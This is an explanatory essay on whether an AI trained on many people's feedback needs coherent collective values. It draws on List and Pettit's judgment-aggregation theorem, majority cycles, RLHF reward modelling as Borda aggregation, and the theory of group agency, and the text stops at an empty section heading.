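# Whether an AI that serves many people must hold coherent collective values

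## How consistent people can give an AI inconsistent instructions

An AI that serves many people has to act on some set of values, but those people disagree about what the values should be. Its developers can combine their views into a single set that represents everyone. Must that set be coherent, meaning free of contradictions and circular preferences, before the AI can act on it well, or can the AI leave some of the public's conflicts unresolved?

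An AI's constituency is the people on whose behalf it acts and whose judgments or preferences it should reflect. Its collective values are the judgments and preferences it treats as those of the whole constituency when it acts. Ordinary training already produces such values. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, people compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a learned function that gives each possible response a single score, and train the AI to produce responses that score highly. If the people comparing responses share a standard, fitting the reward model amounts to estimating that standard. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that if they don't share one, the fitting merges their conflicting preferences into one collective preference and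 obscures how they were combined. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many individual judgments or rankings into one collective result, and social choice theory is the mathematical study of such rules.

An aggregation rule can combine people's preferences or their judgments, and combining either can produce contradictions. *Unpacking the Court* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1986) distinguishes the two. Someone who prefers meat does not contradict someone who prefers fish, but "meat is healthier" and "fish is healthier" cannot both be right, so each speaker has a reason to reconsider. An evaluator who calls an AI's output unsafe is making a judgment, while one who simply likes answer A better than answer B is stating a preference.

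Consistent people can give an AI inconsistent instructions when they rank three or more options, or when they answer two questions and the answer to one bears on the other. This does not happen with a single yes-or-no question. Christian List explains in *Social Choice Theory* that, for such questions, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule that gives a result for every pattern of votes, weights all voters equally, favours neither option and responds in the same direction when a voter changes sides.

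### Three evaluators and one output

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with connected questions. Everyone agrees that an AI should give an output if and only if it is both safe and helpful. Three evaluators judge one output.

| | Safe? | Helpful? | Give it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | yes | no | no |
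| Evaluator 2 | no | yes | no |
| Evaluator 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes (2 to 1) | yes (2 to 1) | no (2 to 1) |

Each evaluator reasons correctly from the shared rule, but majorities judge that the output is safe, that it is helpful, and that the AI should withhold it. The shared rule forbids this combination. This is a discursive dilemma, in which majorities accept each premise of an argument but a majority rejects its conclusion, even though every individual is consistent.

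Whether the AI releases the output now depends on the voting procedure. Under a premise-based procedure, the evaluators vote on safety and on helpfulness and accept whatever follows, so the AI releases the output. Under a conclusion-based procedure, they vote only on whether to release it and take no collective view of the reasons, so the AI withholds it.

The dilemma arises because the majority on each question is a different group of people. Evaluators 1 and 3 think the output is safe, evaluators 2 and 3 think it is helpful, and only evaluator 3 thinks it is both. Three million people split in the same proportions would produce the same result. With more premises, the overlap can disappear. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes a company whose employee-owners must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do so if the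 danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. If each of three workers doubts a different one of these premises, each premise still passes by two votes to one. A premise-based procedure then commits the company to buying the guard, even though all three workers oppose it.

People first noticed the problem in courts. Kornhauser and Sager described a criminal appeal on two grounds, a coerced confession and improper jury selection, either of which would overturn the conviction. Judge A accepts only the first ground, Judge B accepts only the second, and Judge C accepts neither. If the judges vote issue by issue, each ground fails by two votes to one and the conviction stands, although two of the three judges believe the trial was unfair. Kornhauser and Sager thought this result was unfair to the defendant, but they also saw an advantage in voting on each issue, which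 may make it easier for a court to treat similar cases alike.

Legal scholars named the puzzle the doctrinal paradox. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2003) observed that it can arise without legal doctrine, in any group whose opinions on some matters bear on others, and that it can build up over time. In an example from his work with List, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending, and in September must decide whether to cut spending elsewhere. A majority vote against those cuts may contradict the earlier votes. A developer who consults the public on one policy question at a time runs the same risk.

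Pettit described the group as facing a choice between responsiveness and rationality. Responsiveness is the degree to which the group's positions follow what its members think on each question, while rationality concerns those positions taken together. A group can have either but isn't guaranteed both. He held that a group with purposes of its own has to choose rationality.

### Twenty-three voters and a majority cycle

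Nicolas de Condorcet described the corresponding problem for preferences much earlier, in 1785. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate it with 23 voters who rank three options, A, B and C. For an AI, these options might be candidate responses to the same prompt.

| Number of voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

A beats B by 12 votes to 11, with support from the two groups of four that rank A first and the four who rank C, A, B. B beats C by 13 to 10, with support from the first group of four and the nine. C beats A by 15 to 8, with support from the nine, the four who rank C, A, B, and the final two. Majorities therefore prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is called a majority cycle. Whichever response the AI gives, a majority would have preferred a particular other one. Voting theorists have devised many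 rules that break such cycles, but the rules produce different rankings from these same 23 ballots.

The cycle and the safe-and-helpful case are closely related. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004), a sequel to their 2002 article, List and Pettit treat a ranking as a set of judgments of the form "A is better than B". Majorities of the 23 accept that A is better than B and that B is better than C. Every voter also accepts that if both are true, A is better than C, but a majority denies that A is better than C. On this reading, a majority cycle is a discursive dilemma about rankings.

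The translation works less well in reverse. One could treat each complete package of judgments as an option and ask how people rank the packages, but evaluator 1's answers show only which package she likes best, not whether she would rather the group adopt evaluator 2's package or evaluator 3's.

### Why a better voting rule does not remove the problem

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem is not limited to majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and its denial. The safe-and-helpful case fits if P is "safe", Q is "helpful" and "give it" stands for "P and Q". They looked for a rule that meets four conditions.

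- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual views, provided that each person's views are rational.
- Collective rationality: the collective views are complete (for every proposition, the group accepts it or its denial), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the group accepts whatever follows from what it already accepts).
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if people swap their views with one another, so nobody's opinion carries extra weight.
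- Systematicity: the collective answer to a question depends only on how individuals answer that question, and it depends on their answers in the same way for every question.

No rule satisfies all four, as the example of the three evaluators shows. Anonymity and systematicity together require the group to give the same answer to any two propositions with equally many supporters. "Safe", "helpful" and "withhold it" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, "give it" follows from "safe" and "helpful", which contradicts "withhold it". If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "give it", because it has not accepted "withhold it". But "give it" entails "safe", so the group must also accept "safe", which contradicts the assumption that it accepts none of the three.

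For larger odd-numbered groups, List and Pettit add people in pairs, one who accepts both premises and one who rejects both, which keeps the three head counts equal. For even-numbered groups, they split the members evenly over "P and Q", so the group must accept both it and its denial, or neither. The argument doesn't assume majority rule, so it also rules out two-thirds thresholds and every other rule that meets the conditions.

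In the best-known result in social choice theory, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining the rankings of two or more people over three or more options meets a list of conditions similar to List and Pettit's. Universal domain is the same, except that it applies to rankings instead of judgments. Collective rationality requires the collective ranking to compare every pair of options and be transitive, so that if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Where List and Pettit require anonymity, Arrow required only that there be no dictator, a person whose strict preferences always prevail. The counterpart of systematicity is a weaker condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the collective ranking of A and B to depend only on how individuals rank A and B. Arrow also required that if everybody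 prefers A to B, so does the group, a condition List and Pettit don't need. Because the conditions differ in strength, neither theorem is a simple corollary of the other.

Systematicity is the condition most open to doubt, and List and Pettit concede that it is demanding. In their 2004 comparison, they show that a systematic rule overlooks whether each person's answers are consistent. Two evaluators might call the output safe and helpful but vote to withhold it, while a third calls it unsafe and unhelpful but votes to give it. All three are inconsistent, yet their totals match those of the three consistent evaluators above. A rule that settles each question from its own total cannot tell the two groups apart, so it is less surprising that consistent people can receive an inconsistent answer.

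### Ways out

Each condition of the theorem marks a possible exit, and List and Pettit went through them in turn.

A group can give up universal domain if its members' views are similar enough in structure. One sufficient condition is that an odd number of people can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all at one end. The majority then agrees on every question with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent. The three evaluators cannot form such a line. If evaluator 2 came to think the output unhelpful as well as unsafe, they could line up in the order 2, 1, 3, and the majorities would agree with evaluator 1 that the output is safe but unhelpful and should be withheld. Deliberation may bring people closer to this condition, but the developer of an AI for a large and divided public can hardly rely on it.

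Giving up anonymity means giving somebody authority. That person might decide everything, or might decide only when the votes conflict and be subject to appeal, as company directors answer to shareholders. Companies that train an AI on a written list of principles face the same problem. Halpern and colleagues note that the list results from aggregation, and that someone must still use discretion when its principles conflict.

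The group has more room to relax systematicity. It can use the premise-based procedure, in which its votes on the premises settle the conclusion, provided the premises are logically independent. The difficulty is agreeing which propositions are the premises. One evaluator may decide whether the AI should release an output by asking whether it is safe, while another may be surer that the AI should withhold it than about either reason. Pettit pointed out that a group can also reason backwards, keeping its vote on the conclusion and overruling its vote on a premise.

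A more general version settles the questions in a fixed order. The group decides each by majority unless its earlier answers already dictate the result. With the three evaluators, the order determines everything:

| Order of questions | Safe? | Helpful? | Give it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, helpful, give it | yes | yes | yes |
| Give it, safe, helpful | yes | no | no |
| Give it, helpful, safe | no | yes | no |

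The answers in each row are consistent, but the answer to the last question always goes against the majority view on that question. Whoever sets the agenda therefore has a good deal of power over the AI's behaviour.

The group can also give up completeness and leave some questions unanswered. Suppose there are k questions and the group accepts an answer only when more than (k − 1)/k of its members support it. Fewer than 1/k of the members then dissent from each accepted answer, so the dissenters across all k questions cannot include everyone. At least one person agrees with every accepted answer, and since that person is consistent, so is the group. But this threshold is hard to meet. With three questions, support must exceed two thirds, so the three evaluators would have to be unanimous, and they end up with no collective view on any question.

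List and Pettit dismissed the two remaining ways out, which are to tolerate contradictions or to accept the premises without drawing the conclusion. They doubted that such irrational views could guide action. The theorem does not prove this claim about what action requires.

Later work added a rule that decides all the questions together. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) defines a distance-based procedure that lists every consistent set of answers, counts how many individual answers each set contradicts, and chooses the set with the lowest count. When the majority's views are consistent, the procedure returns them unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces such rules to belief merging, the study of how to combine conflicting bodies of information into a consistent one. Conitzer and colleagues point to this strategy in answering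 the worry that feedback from a diverse public would make an AI erratic.

The strategy ensures consistency, but it may leave the decision open. In the safe-and-helpful case there are four consistent sets of answers. "Unsafe, unhelpful, withhold" contradicts five of the nine individual answers, while the other three sets, which are the three evaluators' own views, contradict four each. Because those three tie, something else has to determine whether the AI releases the output. For the 23 voters, the strategy does pick a single ranking. Counted across every voter and every pair, the order B, C, A has the fewest disagreements, with 30, followed by C, A, B with 32. B, C, A has the fewest because it overrules the narrowest majority, the 12 voters who put A above B.

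Another way to combine rankings is the Borda count, which scores each option by how often voters prefer it to the others. It always produces an orderly ranking, but it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, because votes about C can affect the order of A and B. Standard reward model training already uses this method in effect, whether or not the developers intended it. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem that the usual training method ranks responses exactly by their Borda scores in an idealised setting with complete data and no limits on how the model may score responses.

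The Borda count also qualifies List and Pettit's account of what goes wrong. It uses only pairwise totals, so it is equally unable to distinguish consistent voters from inconsistent ones, yet it never produces a cycle. Cycles come from deciding each question in isolation, and a rule that pools the totals across questions avoids them.

### A ladder of coherence

Writers who disagree about whether an AI needs coherent values often have different standards of coherence in mind, some stricter than others. Each stricter standard includes the looser ones and adds to them.

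1. Logical consistency: everything the AI accepts could be true at once.
2. No cycles: the AI never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or follows any longer loop of that kind.
3. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
4. Completeness: the AI compares every pair of options, and on every question it accepts one answer or the other.
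5. Expected-utility form: the AI's preferences fit a single scale of numbers, and it ranks uncertain prospects by their average value, weighting each outcome by its probability.

The lowest rung is slightly stronger than the condition List and Pettit call consistency, which only rules out accepting both a proposition and its negation. Someone who accepted "P", "if P then Q" and "not Q" would meet their condition. The conflict shows up only if deductive closure is also required, because that person must then accept "Q" as well.

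Consistency does not by itself rule out cycles. "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A" contradict one another only if "better than" is transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A person who rejects transitivity can hold all three without a logical contradiction, so anyone who objects to cycles needs a further argument, e.g. about what happens to an agent that acts on them.

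An example with two voters shows that a group can meet some of the middle rungs without meeting the others. One voter ranks the options A, B, C and the other ranks them C, A, B. Under a rule that List and Pettit discuss, the group prefers one option to another only when both voters do, and treats every other pair as equally good. The group then prefers A to B, but rates B level with C and C level with A. These preferences contain no strict cycle, but they violate transitivity, which would require B to be at least as good as A. If the group instead takes no view on how C compares with A or B, its preferences are transitive but incomplete. Completeness alone guarantees very little, since the majority preferences of the 23 voters cover every pair of options and still form a cycle.

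The top rung requires information that no ranking contains. An AI's ranking of A above B above C doesn't determine whether it would choose B for certain over a coin toss between A and C. That depends on how much it values each outcome. If it values A at 10 and C at 0, the toss is worth 5 on average, so an AI that values B at 6 takes B and one that values B at 4 takes the toss.

Training with a reward model puts an AI's objective on this top rung by construction. The reward model gives each response one number, which ranks every pair of responses, so the ranking cannot contain a cycle. In the standard objective that Halpern and colleagues describe, training maximises the expected reward, less a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. A reward model fitted to the 23 voters would still assign A, B and C one number each, and the scores would not show that the majorities' preferences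 form a cycle.

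## The argument that whatever acts for a group must be consistent

List and Pettit's theorem leaves open whether a group should give up consistency or give up following its members on every question. Their case for consistency comes from their theory of what an agent is, which they develop most fully in their book *Group Agency* (2011). A group agent is a group organised so that it forms beliefs and goals of its own and acts on them, and they hold that a group that tolerates contradictions cannot be one. By coherence they mostly mean logical consistency, the least demanding kind, and a readiness to draw the obvious conclusions from what one already accepts.

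### What makes something an agent

The book's first example of an agent is a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright on a table. As *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarises the theory, an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that motivate it, and the capacity to process both and act on them. The robot registers that a cylinder has fallen, has the goal of keeping cylinders upright, and goes over to lift it.

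This definition does not require a brain. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) describes agency as something that can run on biological, electronic or social hardware, where social hardware means an organised group such as a firm, a court or a state. He thinks firms really do have goals, because economists cannot explain what firms do without referring to those goals, and we have provisional grounds for believing in whatever our best explanations require. By the same reasoning, the pedestrians on a street are not a group agent, because nobody explains their movements by a shared goal. Workers on strike are not a group agent either, because although they act together, the agents are still the individual workers. A group whose members disagree can still be an agent, so long as its overall behaviour can only be explained by treating it as one.

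A state counts as a belief or a goal only if it works roughly as beliefs and goals do. List and Pettit therefore add minimal standards of rationality, which concern three relationships:

- Attitudes and facts: the robot should register a cylinder as fallen when it has fallen.
- Attitudes and action: having registered this, the robot should go and lift the cylinder.
- Attitudes and other attitudes: the robot should not register the same cylinder as both fallen and upright.

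Pettit states the standards as tendencies. An agent that believes P and meets evidence against P must tend to stop believing it. If it believes P and learns that P implies Q, it must tend to believe Q or give up one of the other two beliefs. He expects this only within feasible limits and under favourable conditions. People hold many contradictory beliefs and are still agents, because they usually try to resolve a contradiction once they notice it.

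### The argument step by step

Applied to groups, the theory yields the following argument.

1. An agent has goals and representations of the world, and it acts on them.
2. Something counts as an agent only if, in favourable conditions, its attitudes fit the facts, its actions fit its attitudes, and its attitudes fit one another.
3. A group with a common purpose has to make judgments about its opportunities and the best means of pursuing that purpose, and these judgments accumulate and come to bear on one another.
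4. If the group adopts the majority's view on each question, its judgments can contradict one another even though every member is consistent.
5. A group that tolerates such contradictions cannot pursue its purpose effectively, or convince anyone that it is pursuing it.
6. A group that is to act as an agent must therefore test its judgments for consistency as a set, and overrule the majority somewhere when they fail.
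7. On the question where it overrules the majority, the group's view will differ from what most of its members think.

Pettit calls the sixth step collectivising reason, which means applying the standards of reason to the group's judgments as well as to each member's. His example of the seventh step is the employee-owned company whose three workers all oppose buying the safety guard. If the company votes on the premises, the chairperson can truthfully announce that the company intends to buy the guard, even though no worker intends it yet. The workers form their own intentions afterwards, in response to the company's.

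He denies that this involves any mysterious group mind. Once we know every member's judgments and the procedure they all accept, we know the group's judgments too. But, as List explains, the group's view on a question does not always follow from the members' views on that same question. For example, the company's view on the guard depends on what the workers think about the premises.

Because the fourth step rests on the theorem, critics have challenged other steps. The economist Robert Sugden rejects the second because he denies that agency requires consistency. The fifth step also needs scrutiny because it combines a claim about effectiveness with a claim about reputation. Pettit reasons that actions based on conflicting judgments cannot all advance the same purpose. He also says that a political party whose policies contradict one another would become a laughing-stock and lose its hold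 on its members. The reputational damage would occur only if an audience cared about the contradiction, whereas the loss of effectiveness would occur even if nobody were watching.

There is also a gap between the fourth step and the sixth. Voting question by question can produce contradictions, but a group whose members largely agree might vote that way for years without producing one, and it would satisfy the standard in the second step throughout. Pettit answers that a group with a lasting purpose will eventually face a question that its earlier judgments have already settled. Even then, his argument requires the group only to repair contradictions when they arise. He allows that a group may occasionally live with an inconsistency, openly or covertly, but claims that it could not do so in general and remain an effective or credible agent.

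A further difficulty is that a divided public may not agree on which judgments bear on which, and without some agreement nobody can make its judgments consistent. The three evaluators collectively contradicted themselves only because they all accepted the same rule about when to release an output. Pettit likewise has in mind questions that everybody concerned regards as connected. If part of the public thinks helpfulness has nothing to do with whether an AI should release an output, the majority verdicts of "safe", "helpful" and "withhold it" contradict a principle that only some people hold.

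### Why contradictions close to action matter most

List and Pettit think consistency matters most for attitudes closely tied to action. This follows from their account of agency, in which attitudes matter because they guide what the agent does. If the employee-owned company accepts both that the guard works and that it doesn't, it has reason both to buy the guard and to save the money, and it cannot do both. But its work can carry on as before if its archives contain two incompatible stories about who founded the company.

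The conflict between the two stories about the founder can do no harm until a decision depends on it, such as how to respond to a claim by the founder's heirs. A logician might object that in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction, so one could derive from the two stories both that the guard works and that it doesn't. This would be a serious problem for a company that accepted every logical consequence of its views, but real agents derive very few consequences, and they do so when a decision calls for it.

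How directly a judgment affects action can therefore change. Suppose an AI adopts all three majority verdicts, records the disputed output as safe and helpful, and withholds it. Withholding the output is a definite action, and the contradiction does not prevent it. But if a second program later publishes everything recorded as safe and helpful, the two systems will undo each other's work.

The link with action also limits how many questions a group has to answer. Pettit observes that organised groups form views only on a limited range of matters connected with their purpose. The company needs a view on electrical safety but not on abortion. A general-purpose AI has no such narrow remit, and its users may ask about either subject. The wider the range of questions on which it must act for the people it serves, the more ways their collective judgments can conflict.

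### Why earlier decisions bind a group

Pettit accepts that a group can avoid the problem in a single decision by not agreeing on reasons. If its members vote for the same policy on different grounds, as people in politics often do, there are no collective premises for the conclusion to contradict. This stops working over time because earlier decisions become premises for later ones. Once the party in Pettit's example has made its promises on taxes and defence, it has largely settled what it can spend elsewhere, whatever reasons its members had for each vote.

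Consistency alone would not make the earlier promises binding, because the party could remain consistent by cancelling an old promise whenever a new vote conflicted with it. Pettit therefore argues separately that the party must also be constant. Nobody could take it seriously if it always resolved conflicts by abandoning its past commitments, so it must often decide new questions in line with them, though it may revoke a commitment from time to time.

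An AI can be consistent at any given time without being constant over time. A developer might survey the public every year, combine the answers into a consistent set and retrain the AI on it. Each year's version would be consistent, but the AI would be constant only if public opinion were. Pettit argues for constancy on the grounds that other people need it in order to rely on a group, so his argument applies here to the extent that people have relied on the AI. Someone who had planned around the AI's answers last year would have grounds to complain about a change that a new user would lack.

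To honour its commitments, a group also needs feedback about what they are. In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit describe a straw-vote procedure that provides this feedback. The members vote on each new question, and somebody checks the result against the group's earlier judgments. If there is a conflict, the members hear about it and decide whether to give up the new judgment or an old one. Under a rule that settles questions in a fixed order, by contrast, the earlier answers always win. Because the members can see their joint commitments and respond to them, the group does something closer to reasoning than to calculation.

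A written record of a group's decisions is not enough, because the members must also think of those decisions as what "we" have said. Pettit gives the example of a man who learns that someone called PP believes P and believes that P implies Q. Unless the man realises that he is PP, he has no reason to adjust his own beliefs. Similarly, members who read their group's past decisions as a report about some organisation will feel no pressure to act on them.

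The standard way of training a reward model has no such feedback. Nobody tells the people who compare responses that their combined choices conflict, or asks them which ones they would withdraw. Fitting the scores removes the conflict without their help. The resulting AI may well be consistent, but by Pettit's standard, the people whose choices trained it have not reasoned together.

Pettit does not think every collection of people should be held to these standards. An opinion poll may find that the public wants lower taxes and more spending on defence and everything else. Critics could fairly accuse a party that adopted this programme of contradicting itself, but they could not fairly accuse the public, because each respondent may be consistent and the public as a whole has never undertaken to make its opinions fit together. This matters for AI because the constituency of a widely used system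 usually resembles the public in the poll more than the party.

### How an AI differs from a corporation

List extends the argument to machines, and he finds close parallels between them and corporations. Both can have goals, represent the world and act on it without being human, and both combine information from many sources. He adds that each must satisfy certain conditions of rationality "at the level of the entity as a whole" to function well. He also suggests that a group agent is a special case of artificial intelligence, with people in place of circuits.

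List offers the remark about rationality as a topic for further work and does not argue for it at length. If it is right, an AI that counts as an agent must be reasonably consistent. It doesn't follow that the people it serves must have consistent collective values, because they are a different entity. As List points out, people make up a group, but they usually only cause an AI to exist and behave as it does. A company's judgments depend only on its members' judgments and the procedure they follow, while an AI's also depend on its design and later experience, so two AIs trained on the same people's opinions could reach different conclusions. List compares the makers of an AI to the parents of an adult. The parents did much to shape their child, but the child's actions are now the child's own.

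Consistency is easier for a separate agent that merely learns from a group's members, because List and Pettit's theorem does not constrain that agent's beliefs. A developer can train an AI to give consistent answers by discarding some of the feedback or adding its own principles. But the further the AI's answers depart from the feedback, the weaker the case that they express what the constituency thinks. If the developer wants the AI's position on every question to match the majority's, the theorem applies again.

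List's main concern is responsibility, which also bears on whose consistency is at issue. He discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry whose sinking in the English Channel in 1987 killed almost two hundred people. An inquiry found carelessness at every level of the ferry company, but the courts held no one responsible to a degree that matched the harm. To close such gaps, List would hold the company itself responsible, and he tentatively defends doing the same for sufficiently capable AI systems. On his account, individuals are responsible for what a company or an AI does only to the extent that they carried out its actions, authorised them or designed the system.

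Most people whose opinions go into an AI's training have not authorised it to speak for them. If the AI promises something in March and contradicts itself in June, they haven't broken their word. Their position would be different if they had authorised it, so the force of the group-agency argument depends on the AI's role.

### An organ, a trustee or a counting device

An AI may serve as an organ of its constituency, as a board of directors does for a company. For example, the members of a housing cooperative might authorise an AI to negotiate with builders in the cooperative's name. When the AI agrees to pay for a new roof, so has the cooperative. If the members then vote against every way of raising the money, the builder can still enforce the agreement. In such a case, the group's own values must be consistent, at least where they bear on its dealings with others.

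For people to act through an AI in this way, they must already be a group agent or become one by adopting the AI. According to Pettit's *Five elements of group agency* (2023), a group agent must act flexibly as its goals require, and its members must knowingly go along with the guidance of an authorised spokesperson or a "constructed voice", which enables the group to make and honour commitments. An AI could serve as either the spokesperson or the constructed voice. If the cooperative's members agree to stand by whatever the AI decides, its decisions are the cooperative's, and the AI only has to be consistent itself. If the AI has to construct the group's voice from the members' votes, it needs a procedure for resolving the discursive dilemma.

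In his earlier essay, Pettit allows members to endorse a procedure silently, without a vote, provided that they could leave or object, everyone knows they could, and they choose not to. Many constituencies fail this test. People who don't know that an AI speaks for them, or who can't contest what it says, haven't endorsed it by keeping quiet. The same citizens may pass the test as members of a state but fail it as survey respondents. An AI that issues building permits for the state takes on the state's laws and past undertakings, whereas an AI trained on a survey of the citizens inherits no commitments from them, because they made none by answering it.

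An AI may instead be a separate agent that acts for clients, as a trustee does. If a trustee manages a house that three siblings have inherited, one sibling may want to sell it, another to rent it out and the third to live in it. The trustee must not sign both a contract to sell the house and a ten-year lease that forbids selling it. Her decisions and the beliefs behind them must be consistent, but the siblings can continue to disagree.

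A trustee can hold consistent beliefs about clients whose collective views are inconsistent. Most of the three evaluators think the output is safe, most think it is helpful, and most want the AI to withhold it. The AI can believe all three of these facts without contradiction. It would contradict itself only if it also adopted each majority's opinion as its own. If its instructions are to follow the majority on the final decision, it can withhold the output and accurately explain that most evaluators thought it was safe.

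An AI can also store this information as proportions, which groups generally cannot do. Pettit notes that a group records its judgments as yes or no and has no degrees of belief. An AI can record that two thirds of the evaluators think the output is safe, two thirds think it is helpful and one third think it is both. These proportions obey the rules of probability because they are averages over people who are each consistent. The contradiction appears only when each proportion is converted into a yes or a no. However, the share of evaluators who call an output safe is not the probability that it is safe, and the AI still has to decide whether to release it.

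The trustee's instructions can bring back the demand for consistent collective judgments. Pettit mentions committees and trusts that must decide only on the basis of certain considerations. If a charter obliges an AI to release whatever its constituency judges to be safe and helpful, the AI cannot just follow the vote to withhold. It must either treat the votes on safety and helpfulness as decisive or find a reason to reopen one of them. People who write such a charter should therefore decide in advance whether the AI should follow the public's judgments on those two questions or its vote on the release itself.

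At the other extreme, an AI might only count votes or carry them out. A program that reports two votes to one for "safe", for "helpful" and for "withhold it" has done its job if the totals are right. It has no duty to make the results consistent, and changing one to do so would make it a worse counter. Pettit mentions the view that an agent's behaviour has to come from its own internal organisation, rather than from remote control or advance rigging, and he thinks organised groups pass that test. Standards for agents don't apply to a vote counter because it fails the test.

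It is harder to carry out votes mechanically than to report them. Suppose a town votes to spend its surplus on a road and, on a separate ballot, to spend the same surplus on a clinic. A program can report both results, but it can't carry out both. If it returns the question to the town, it is still acting mechanically. If it works out which project the voters would care about more and pays for that one, it has exercised judgment, and people can reasonably ask whether its judgments are consistent with one another.

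| Role of the AI | What must be consistent | What may remain inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Organ through which the constituency acts | The constituency's collective values, where they bear on its actions and commitments | The members' views compared with one another |
| Trustee or other separate agent | The AI's own beliefs and decisions | The constituency's collective values, unless the AI's instructions tell it to act on them as a set |
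| Device that reports or executes votes | Nothing beyond each single result, which must be correct and possible to carry out | The results compared with one another |

Most current AI assistants are closest to the trustee. They do much more than count votes, since they interpret vague requests and choose among many acceptable answers, and their users have not formed a body that speaks through them. They may also be organs of the companies that build them. A company is a group agent on every version of the theory, and if it publishes principles for its AI, its customers can hold it to them. The consistency that people may then demand from the AI comes from the company's commitments and does not require the public's collective values to be coherent.

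### One model in millions of conversations

A trustee for three siblings makes a few decisions about one house, whereas a widely used model talks with millions of people separately and may give them different responses. Whether this is incoherent depends on how the responses differ.

A model that suggests lamb stew to Ana and lentils to Ben does not contradict itself, because both suggestions serve the single aim of helping people cook what they like. Many conflicts of value in a large constituency disappear in this way, because people do not all need the same answer. The majority cycle among the 23 voters is equally harmless if A, B and C are answers that each voter can receive privately, since the model can then give every voter their first choice.

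The model has less room to vary its factual claims. If it tells one pregnant woman that a medicine is safe and tells another in the same state of health that it is dangerous, one of them has received false information. On disputed questions, the model can avoid contradicting itself by attributing its answers. It can tell one user what Catholic teaching holds about contraception and another what a school of Islamic law holds, without endorsing either. This works only if the users understand that the model is reporting a position.

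The case is harder when the model gives the disputed output to one user and refuses it to another whose request and circumstances are the same. This is still not strictly a contradiction, since an agent can do one thing on Monday and another on Tuesday. It becomes one if the model also accepts that like cases should be treated alike. The second user's complaint is about fairness, and it resembles what the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called integrity, the concern for treating citizens by common principles.

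Treating two users differently is consistent only if they differ in a way that is relevant to the decision. Two users always differ in something, if only the spelling of their names, so without this requirement almost any pattern of behaviour could be defended as consistent. A user's age seems relevant to advice about alcohol, but a large constituency will disagree about whether a user's religion or country is relevant to advice about divorce. A developer has to take a position on such questions to decide whether the model is treating people consistently.

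Conversations may also work against one another, as when two users bidding for the same flat each ask the model to help them win it. If a single agent is conducting both conversations, it has two goals that it cannot both achieve, and List and Pettit's standard seems to count against it. If each conversation is a separate agent, each has only one goal and no internal conflict, much like two solicitors who trained at the same college and represent opposing clients.

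The theory suggests that the two bidders' conversations involve separate agents. List ascribes agency where we need it to explain behaviour. We could explain why the model drafted a particular offer for the flat by citing its goal in that conversation, without mentioning the other bidder's. Pettit emphasises a record of past commitments, which supports the same conclusion when the conversations share no memory, since the model in one conversation cannot take account of what it undertook in the other. The conclusion changes if the developer gives the model a common memory, or if many copies work together on one project. Those copies have a joint record and a joint purpose, and they can fail by Pettit's standards in the same way as a political party.

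Even when conversations are separate, the developer can compare decisions from two of them and ask whether it would defend both. The straw-vote procedure builds much the same check into a group. If the developer would defend both decisions, it has a policy that distinguishes between the cases; otherwise, it has found a problem to fix that no single conversation would have revealed.

### Several AIs for several groups

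If the trouble comes from combining the views of people who disagree, developers could build separate AIs for separate groups, each trained only on the judgments of that group's members. The group-agency argument would then apply to each AI, or to each group that acts through one, and no one would need to produce a consistent set of values for the entire public.

Grouping people by their views does make consistency easier to achieve. The 23 voters can be divided according to the option they rank first:

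| Group | Members | Majority ranking within the group |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 8 | A, then B and C tied |
| B first | 9 | B, C, A |
| C first | 6 | C, A, B |

None of the three groups has a majority cycle, so an AI could follow a consistent ranking when acting for each of them. If the options are private answers, everyone gets the one they prefer, so the division within a group does no harm.

The members' original cycle returns when the three AIs have to choose one option for everybody, even though each AI acts on consistent values. Suppose each AI casts all its members' votes for the option its group prefers, and abstains where the group is tied. A beats B by 14 votes to 9, B beats C by 9 to 6, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Separate AIs suit matters where different people can have different outcomes, such as the tone of an answer or the religious tradition it draws on. People still need a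 common decision about a shared road, or about a dangerous capability that would affect everyone once any one group had it.

A small group may also disagree internally, and three people are enough for a discursive dilemma. People who are similar on one subject may differ on another, so a division that works for questions about religion may fail for questions about taxes. Whoever draws the boundaries also has some control over the results, as does whoever sets the order of questions on an agenda.

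People also belong to more than one group. A nurse may get one recommendation about a strike from her union's AI and the opposite from her church's. Pettit considered a similar conflict, in which a person leans one way as an individual and another as a member of an organisation. He gave priority to the individual, who has to decide whether to act in her own name or in the organisation's. On that view, neither AI needs to adjust its values to the other's, and the nurse has to reconcile them.

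## The argument that groups need not be consistent

List and Pettit expect a group, much like a person, to notice when its judgments conflict and do something about it. Economists disputed that expectation decades before *Group Agency* appeared. Some of the theory's critics think rationality is a standard only for individuals. Others think a group can act perfectly well while contradicting itself.

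### Rationality belongs to individuals

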